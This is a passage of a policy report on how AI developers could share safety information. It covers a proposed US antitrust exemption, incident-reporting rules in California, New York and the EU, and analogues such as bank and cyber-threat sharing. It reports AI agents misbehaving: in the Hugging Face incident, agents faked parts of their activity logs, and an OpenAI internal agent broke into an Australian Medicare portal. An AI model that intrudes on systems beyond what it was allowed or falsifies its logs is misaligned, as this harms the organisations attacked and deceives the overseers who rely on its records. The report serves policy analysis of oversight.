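To qualify, companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, although the bill's definition allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes. This test is hard for courts to apply when an action serves both security and profit. For example, blocking a Chinese distillation campaign would protect both national security and the developers' sales, and the developers would have to show that protecting sales was only a minor part of their purpose.

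A company that receives information keeps its exemption only if it uses the information to deal with covered AI security risks and has reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. For example, it could let its safety staff see capability warnings but not the managers who schedule releases. As worded, this condition applies to the recipient, so a company that sent a warning in good faith would apparently keep its own exemption even if a rival misused the warning.

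The exemption works as an affirmative defence. If someone sues, the companies have to prove it more likely than not that they acted in good faith and only for the purpose the exemption covers. A company would therefore want to record why it sent each message. It could still face an expensive lawsuit, because a plaintiff may dispute its purpose and demand internal documents before a court decides.

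The bill rules out using the information-sharing exemption for price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. It wouldn't protect developers who agreed to boycott a user, even if a misuse report had described that user accurately. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing and boycotts among the things the bill doesn't protect. In the bill itself, however, these exclusions apply only to information sharing and assistance, not to the separate exemption for coordinated delays. Companies that used a delay to raise prices would still struggle to prove that its purpose was exclusively security.

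That second exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce covered risks. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could apparently begin the same day. It also doesn't limit how long a delay can last.

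The department would have to keep the notice secret and could use it only to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. Secrecy would protect details of dangerous capabilities. But customers and smaller developers might not learn that the leading companies had agreed to hold back a product, and so would find it hard to use the right to sue that the bill otherwise preserves.

The Attorney General could seek an injunction against cooperation that violates antitrust law if the companies fail to prove their purpose. If they prove it, a court could still stop them if the government shows that their actions are likely to increase AI security risks overall. For example, if several developers withheld a model that hospitals needed to find flaws in their software, the government could argue that the delay left the hospitals more exposed to attack, even though the developers meant well.

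### The attempt to add it to the defence bill

On 13 July, ten days before introducing the separate bill, Schiff and Banks tried a faster route by submitting a similar exemption as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026), a routine step that keeps an amendment available for later consideration without adopting or rejecting it.

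The July amendment gave the government more power over the companies than the later bill does. Companies would have had no immunity if the Attorney General determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". A developer could have followed every rule and still lost its protection because an official disagreed with it. Under the later bill, the government has to persuade a court. The later bill also names distillation in the first covered risk and allows companies to agree to delay a model, while the amendment covered only the exchange of information or assistance to coordinate a delay.

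*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Congress had not passed the final bill by early December, and it was unclear whether the bill would include the exemption.

The separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), has moved little. The House version, H.R. 9914, went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2026) showed no further action by late August, and another tracker, PRIA, still listed the Senate version, S. 5105, as introduced. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

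### The debate over an exemption

Supporters argue that some threats are too large for one company to handle. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI gives theft of a frontier model and serious loss of control as examples in the sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Gandhi adds that companies protected by the bill would "lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument for the bill even if antitrust fears are partly a pretext, because passing it would reveal which companies were using those fears as an excuse. The announcement lists 14 endorsers, including the Future of Life Institute and an organisation that shares threat information among hospitals. Google is the only frontier developer on the list.

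One argument for letting companies coordinate delays, made in Just Security, is that limited releases would work only if developers coordinated them. Suppose developer A gives a new model only to trusted partners so that foreign companies can't distill it. If developer B releases a similar model to everyone, the foreign companies can distill B's instead, and A has lost customers without preventing the copying. Just Security makes the same argument about letting the government examine models for more than the 30 days in a recent executive order, because a company that waited longer on its own might lose business to its rivals.

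In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help AI companies coordinate against distillation. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that it later criticized a request by AI companies for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A "moat" is a barrier that protects a business from competitors. The criticism is reasonable, since an agreed slowdown among the leading companies could preserve their lead if it also bound their challengers or reduced the pressure on the leaders to improve. The criticism applies much less to exchanging jailbreaks, because that helps a company's rivals.

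Critics outside the administration are also suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They would still allow some safety talks, and propose a way to structure them until the federal government provides better leadership.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled antitrust experts in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so the answers are weak evidence of the experts' views on information sharing alone. The report quotes seven anonymous answers and doesn't give the number of respondents.

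Their reasons varied. One pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can amend a law, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. This expert also doubted that agencies or courts should weigh public safety against harm to competition at all, and cited the engineers' case. A third thought the government should regulate frontier models directly, because developers had shown that they lack the right incentives. At least one respondent was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

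Guidance would be quicker than a law, but it can't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Chatbot subscribers filed a private lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders as evidence of an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

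The subscribers face obstacles. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors alone isn't enough. Companies may also jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition. But executives who publicly promise one another to slow down are doing more than lobbying. The lawsuit concerns an alleged slowdown, so it isn't evidence that sharing jailbreaks is illegal. But it shows that developers can be sued over safety cooperation even when federal officials haven't accused them of anything.

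The July bill would help only partly in a case like this. The exemption would cover a delay only if the companies had notified the Justice Department beforehand, and they can hardly have notified it of an agreement they deny making.

The bill's two exemptions should therefore be judged separately, and Congress could pass the one for information sharing without the one for delays. The information-sharing exemption would mostly confirm what the law probably allows already, with little harm to competition, and would give lawyers a statute to rely on. The exemption for delays would change the law much more, and most of the criticism concerns agreements to delay.

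### Could a single state authorise cooperation?

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, another article in Just Security, argues that a state could authorise the cooperation itself. This would rely on state-action immunity. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law didn't prohibit a California programme that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up, because the restriction came from the state.

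Private companies can also benefit from this immunity, on two conditions that the Court set out in 1980. The state must have a clearly stated policy of allowing the restriction on competition, and its officials must actively supervise what the companies do. A state legislature could pass a law that lets AI developers exchange safety information and agree on delays, and could appoint an official to review each agreement.

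The state must actually carry out the supervision. In 1992 the Court held that a state's power to reject prices proposed by private companies wasn't enough if officials didn't review them. In 2015 it held that a dental board dominated by practising dentists also needed active state supervision. An industry-run body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI therefore couldn't supervise itself. The state would need staff who understood frontier models well enough to judge whether a delay was justified and who had the power to reject or change it.

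If a state met both conditions, developers would have a stronger defence than agency guidance could give them, because the immunity also applies to private lawsuits under federal antitrust law. The immunity would require more than the July bill in one respect, because an official would have to examine the substance of each agreement rather than just receive a notice.

One state would then supervise decisions that affect customers throughout the country. Other states might object and try to apply their own antitrust laws, and Congress could pass a law overriding the arrangement. A state's approval would also not change EU law, so developers that sell their models in Europe would still have to comply with Article 101.

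## What must AI developers report by law, and to whom?

Laws in California and the European Union now require AI developers to report safety incidents to a government office, and New York's will do the same from 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to warn a rival, and competition law limits what developers may tell one another.

### The rules in California, New York and the EU

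California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026, when the governor signed the amendments in *S. 8828* (New York State Senate). In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act sets the reporting duty, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds the details.

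| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same companies, for models with a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
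| What they must report | A "critical safety incident" | The same | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident happened | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
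| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

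California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

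A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Theft of a frontier model's weights therefore isn't reportable in itself.

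The reports can be very short. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. It can leave out the contributing conditions or missed warnings that would help other developers. A company that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Smaller developers must also report incidents, but in both states only companies with annual revenue above $500 million can be penalized for failing to do so. For a company just above that line, California's maximum penalty is about 0.2% of revenue. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, or 3% of turnover.

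The computing threshold creates another gap. SB 53 requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and encourages them for other models, so a developer that trains a dangerous model more efficiently may not have to report incidents involving it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

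The EU's definition of a serious incident includes less severe harm. It covers a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the code, a company has two days from learning that its model was involved to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

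Illinois has passed a law too, SB 315, with the same definition of an incident as California and New York.

### No federal law yet

Congress hasn't replaced these state laws. Mission Local noted in September that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's own law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state's financial services department had already opened registration for large developers.

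The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that a Republican and a Democratic representative released in June 2026. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes its main terms. Developers would have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or 24 hours if the risk was imminent. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. A company that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day, which would add up much faster than the penalties in either state.

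The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. An accompanying document from one sponsor's office describes the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The slower federal deadline would presumably replace New York's 72-hour one. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would turn the minimum that states require today into a maximum. A single federal recipient would still have some advantages, since a developer could file one report, and federal agencies have more expertise in national security than a state emergency office.

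California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of their own if it is about as strict as their own, or stricter. New York would still want a copy of every report at the same time as the federal authorities.

### Why the Hugging Face breach was not reportable

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was an early test of SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the related incidents at Anthropic and Meta hadn't triggered the law either.

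*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception, could apply. Whether it did depended on several contested questions. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. But in July it wasn't known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and it was even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

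METR's investigation, published after Snow testified, strengthened the case for deception by finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This shows a weakness in the law's design, because a developer may need a long investigation to find out whether it had to report an incident. Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty to report on what the government could learn, for example from unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or a failure of security controls.

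In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), but a governor can't change the statute's definitions. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still urged the state to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

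### Where a report can go next

Travel Rule data go directly from one company to another, and a regulator normally sees a message only if it inspects one of the companies. AI incident reports go to a government office, and other companies that may have the same problem don't learn what happened.

A developer that reports to a government doesn't have to reveal its weaknesses to a competitor. Officials can also warn the police and may have powers to investigate. But other developers can only check their own models for a fault if someone tells them about it, and the laws give officials little scope to do that.

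California's emergency office and attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities". Neither state names companies as recipients. The exemption from public records requests lets officials refuse to release a report to someone who asks for it, but doesn't outright ban them from sharing it. Even so, officials have no clear authority to warn a rival developer.

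In California and New York, large developers must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries may contain early warnings that don't amount to an incident. New York's office can pass them to other government bodies. California's rules are stricter, because its list of reports that officials may pass on doesn't include these summaries.

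Developers may eventually learn something about incidents from official summaries. California's emergency office must produce an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, and New York's must do so from January 2028. Each summary goes to the state's governor and legislators. An incident reported in California in February 2027 would probably first appear in the January 2028 summary, perhaps without its technical cause.

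The EU's AI Office can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for American authorities to learn about incidents that a developer has reported in Europe. The AI Act also requires model providers to inform other companies, but this duty covers documentation about a model's abilities and limits for customers that build it into their own products, not incident reports.

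Some proposals would share this information more widely. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then compare cases more easily, but the reports would stay within government. Arnold and Llerena go further and want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and the public where appropriate.

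### What the duties would have caught in Australia

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website shows what these laws miss. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

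OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, it emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

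Suppose the reporting duties had covered the breach, and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August:

| Rule | Report due by | First recipient |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 72 hours, if already in force | 15 August | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| The EU code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | The European AI Office |
| California's 15 days | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
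| What OpenAI did without a clear duty | 10 September | Services Australia |

All three deadlines would have produced a report sooner, but not to anyone in Australia. California's emergency office could have told the US federal government, which might then have told the Australian government. New York's phrase "other governmental entities" may be broad enough to include a foreign agency. None of these incident rules would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia, the only organisation that could fix the portal.

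The breach probably wasn't reportable in California. It caused no known injury or large loss, and no published evidence shows that the agent deceived OpenAI. The EU rules are less clear. The code mentions serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and this was an internal agent that caused damage outside the EU.

A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. Only better monitoring could have done that. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

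### Should sharing trigger a duty to report?

A voluntary message between developers can affect what they have to tell a government. Suppose developer B warns developer A through the Frontier Model Forum that one of A's agents has broken into a power company and caused a fatal accident. Under New York's rule, A has 72 hours to report, starting when A knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has happened. The rule makes no exception for facts A learned from a competitor.

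The Frontier Model Forum worries that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. A's lawyers might tell its staff to stay out of the scheme, and B might hesitate to send a warning that draws regulators' attention to A, since A could later do the same to B. The Forum also warns that very short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the root cause by then. Two-stage reports, which the EU code uses, would largely solve that problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the emergency.

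The opposite danger is that companies could tell each other about an accident, fix the problem, and treat the matter as closed without telling the government or the public. There is no public evidence that Forum members have done this, but the Forum's agreement is confidential, so outsiders would struggle to find out.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much control a company keeps when it discloses voluntarily. OpenAI let the METR and Redwood researchers examine 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A regulator would want to know both. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information unfairly attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing.

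A rule that sending or receiving a message neither creates nor removes a duty to report can meet both concerns. A jailbreak that caused no harm could stay within the sharing scheme. If A learned from B that A's agent had killed someone, A would have to report the death just as if its own staff had discovered it. Companies would be somewhat less candid under this rule, but mainly about the most serious events, which a government most needs to know about.

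### What a duty to notify other developers would have to define

Lawmakers who wanted something closer to the Travel Rule would first need to decide what triggers a warning. The trigger might be that a model gained access to an outside system without permission or escaped the controls of a test. Either can be checked without proving deception or waiting for someone to get hurt, and the first would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. The definition in SB 53 would be a poor choice, because it would have produced no warnings about the incidents of 2026. Jailbreaks would need a separate trigger, perhaps that the developer has good reason to think the same method works on another company's model.

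The law would also have to name the recipients, since an AI incident has no equivalent of the exchange that receives a crypto transfer. New York's register could provide a starting list. Each large developer must give the state three contacts to answer official questions, and these contacts could also receive warnings. The list would leave out smaller companies and developers without a link to New York, and lawmakers would have to decide whether foreign competitors should receive security details. If a model has attacked an organisation, that organisation should get a separate notice at an address someone monitors all day.

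The Travel Rule's "immediately" deadline would be too strict for AI incidents, because a developer needs some time to understand what happened. The developer could send a short alert within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident had happened, then send corrections and technical details later. Corrections would have to be compulsory, unlike the optional amendments in California and New York. The law might also allow a short delay if an alert would reveal a flaw that attackers could use before anyone had fixed it.

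An agency would then have to check that companies sent their warnings, given that most countries with a Travel Rule law have yet to act against an exchange under it. New York's financial services department could do this, since it already supervises crypto companies and can charge large AI developers for the cost of its new office. It can also require developers to provide further information after an incident and to publish it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Publication would inform rivals without a new duty to notify them, but it would also inform attackers. The agency would need access to developers' internal incident logs to find warnings that companies had withheld.

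## Do rivals share when the law permits but does not require it?

Lawmakers could protect developers that warn each other but leave the choice to them, as the July 2026 bill would. Three older voluntary schemes give some idea of how companies behave under such an arrangement. American banks may tell each other about suspected money laundering, companies may exchange technical data about cyberattacks, and online platforms send each other signals about child abuse.

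| | Section 314(b) | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2001 | 2015 | 2023 |
| Who may share | Registered financial institutions | Any company or public body | Online platforms that the organisers admit |
| What they share | Suspicions about customers and payments | Technical signs of cyberattacks, and defences against them | Usernames, email addresses, keywords and codes for known images |
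| Special legal protection | Protection from lawsuits over the sharing | Protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and public records requests | None; members rely on a contract |

### Banks and section 314(b)

Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing with each other. If a customer of bank A receives dozens of payments, each just under $10,000, from accounts at bank B, bank A can see the payments but doesn't know who opened the accounts.

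1. Both banks register with FinCEN, name a contact person and renew the registration every year.
2. A checks that B is registered.
3. A tells B what it has noticed and asks about the accounts.
4. B answers, or chooses not to.
5. Both keep the information confidential. They may use it to detect and report suspicious activity, or to decide whether to keep an account or make a payment.

If both banks follow these rules, a customer can't successfully sue either one for sharing. The banks may discuss the underlying facts, but they generally may not discuss whether one of them has filed a suspicious activity report.

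American crypto exchanges can also register to share information under section 314(b). An exchange may have to send Mina's name under the Travel Rule, and can choose to explain under section 314(b) why it distrusts her. Comparing how often exchanges do each would be the best available test of what a mandate adds, but there is no official count of sharing under section 314(b) because institutions don't have to tell FinCEN when they do it.

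Several thousand institutions have registered, which is a lot for a voluntary scheme but still a minority of those eligible. A registered bank may also never request or share information. In December 2020, FinCEN had to clarify that a bank may share a suspicion without knowing which crime produced the money, so lawyers had evidently found the scope of the safe harbour unclear for 19 years.

Banks also have a reason to take part that AI developers mostly lack. Banks must report suspicious activity to the government and risk penalties if they miss it, so another bank's answer helps them comply. Because a payment connects the two banks, the one seeking information knows whom to ask and notices if the other doesn't reply.

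### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The 2015 Act lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator", such as the internet address of a server used in an attack, with any other company or the government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The company must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Courts must "promptly" dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules, according to the statute's text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Protection from liability* (2024).

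The Act is purely a safe harbour. It explicitly creates no duty to share an indicator, or to warn anyone or act after receiving one (FindLaw, *Protection from liability*). A company therefore can't be liable under the Act for not taking part.

The best figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched in 2016. Participants connect a server to it, and their security software then exchanges indicators automatically. The totals below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

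| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants | Participants other than federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 | 219 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 | 87 |

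The swings in volume mostly reflect the decisions of two participants. The total fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The total recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined that March. The platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without its contributions, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million.

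The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, although the Act's legal protections were in force throughout. Those protections therefore can't explain the fall, but they weren't enough to prevent it. The inspectors blame the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the service for DHS, for not doing enough to recruit new participants.

Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. According to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the Department of Commerce complained that many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. One Treasury security team received information weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Department of Energy described "information-sharing fatigue" among companies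 that received too many indicators. Some participants told the DHS inspectors that the service was useful, but only 10 of the 135 they contacted replied.

Other reviewers are more positive. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a short review by Congress's audit office, found that the Act had helped sharing and led to the automated tools. Before then, companies had no readily available way to share. The service's figures also miss a lot of sharing, because companies send each other warnings directly and through industry centres. A single participant in the service may also be a centre that passes indicators on to hundreds of members. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Wiley Connect, reports that organisations have shared more over the past decade and often relied on the Act's protections when they did.

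After ten years of an explicit antitrust exemption, the Department of Justice told the inspectors that some companies still believed sharing threat information could cause antitrust problems. These companies may not know the law well, or may find it a convenient reason not to take part. Either way, a similar exemption for AI developers probably wouldn't lead all of them to start sharing incidents immediately.

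### What happened when the protections lapsed

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, which gave a rough test of how much the safe harbour mattered. Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* (2025) reports a former Defense Department adviser's prediction that information sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight".

That didn't happen. Two weeks into the lapse, Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) cited industry sources who said that sharing with the government had slowed because companies were consulting their lawyers more. While the Act was in force, the lawyers had usually known about the sharing but hadn't reviewed each item. Some security companies, including CrowdStrike, promised to keep sharing quickly. About a month into the lapse, a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, said that sharing between industry and government was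 "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025).

Neither side gave figures, but both accounts could be true if companies sent about as many warnings as before and took longer to send each one. The industry sources had an interest in stressing the damage because their members wanted Congress to renew the Act. Andersen wanted that too, so his statement weakened his own case, although it also made his agency look good.

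The lapse was also a mild test, because companies that kept sharing may have expected retroactive protection. A senator introduced a bill to provide it within two weeks, and the renewal that President Trump signed in February 2026 applied from the day the Act expired. A permanent repeal could have had a larger effect.

Congress restored the Act after about six weeks, but it lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). A law of 2 September extended it to 11 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants restrictions on CISA in return (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Companies would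 be unwise to build an expensive sharing system that relies on a protection Congress renews for a few months at a time.

AI developers can already use the Act to share information about ordinary cyberattacks, such as an attempt to break into their servers. It is less certain whether the Act covers jailbreaks. Its definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating security controls, which sounds like a jailbreak, but the threat has to endanger an information system. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen doesn't obviously endanger one. Just Security concludes that the Act doesn't cover the current risks from AI.

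### Lantern and child abuse signals

Lantern is a programme of the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse. It launched publicly in November 2023 with eight companies, including Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox and Snap. Google and Meta also belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

The programme responds to a familiar pattern in which an abuser meets a child on a gaming platform, then persuades the child to move to a private messaging service. The gaming company bans the account, but the messaging company doesn't know. Through Lantern, the gaming company can upload a signal, such as the abuser's email address or username. The messaging company looks for a match, investigates under its own rules and decides what to do. The Tech Coalition warns members that a signal isn't proof of abuse, and the draft misuse report includes a similar safeguard.

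During a pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses from its own investigations. Meta used them to start an investigation and removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages. By the Tech Coalition's count, members had uploaded more than a million signals by the end of 2024 and acted against about 100,000 accounts that year. These are the industry's own figures, but unlike the Forum's announcements, they connect sharing to results.

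Lantern shows that rivals can share data about users without a mandate or a special safe harbour, but its conditions are unusually favourable. No platform gains a commercial advantage when a competitor fails to catch a child abuser. American law already requires platforms to report the abuse material they find to a national clearinghouse, so the larger ones have staff who investigate it. A Lantern signal also describes a user's crime, so the sender doesn't have to admit that its own product failed.

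Misuse reports between AI developers come close to meeting these conditions, and jailbreak signatures come somewhat less close. But Lantern's success, like warnings about distillation, provides little evidence about whether developers would report their own accidents.

### Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made commitments to the White House, including to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards. Nine more made similar commitments over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far all 16 kept their commitments.

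The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Four concern sharing:

- whether the company shares information with other companies
- whether it shares information with governments
- whether it takes part in a forum or other mechanism for sharing
- whether that forum or mechanism shares information about risks

A company scored a point for each indicator it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

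These totals are only a rough guide to sharing, since 26 of the 30 indicators concern other matters, such as watermarks and climate research. Forum membership also helps a company meet the indicator on taking part in a forum, which would explain a small part of the members' lead. On a yes-or-no indicator, a company that sent one warning scores the same as one that sent a hundred.

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. The companies had mostly not promised to publish any evidence. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, perhaps partly because companies don't want to describe their security to thieves. The study's main finding is that outsiders can't tell whether many of the promises were kept. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence and require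 companies to report on their progress.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks in which twelve developers had described how they would manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

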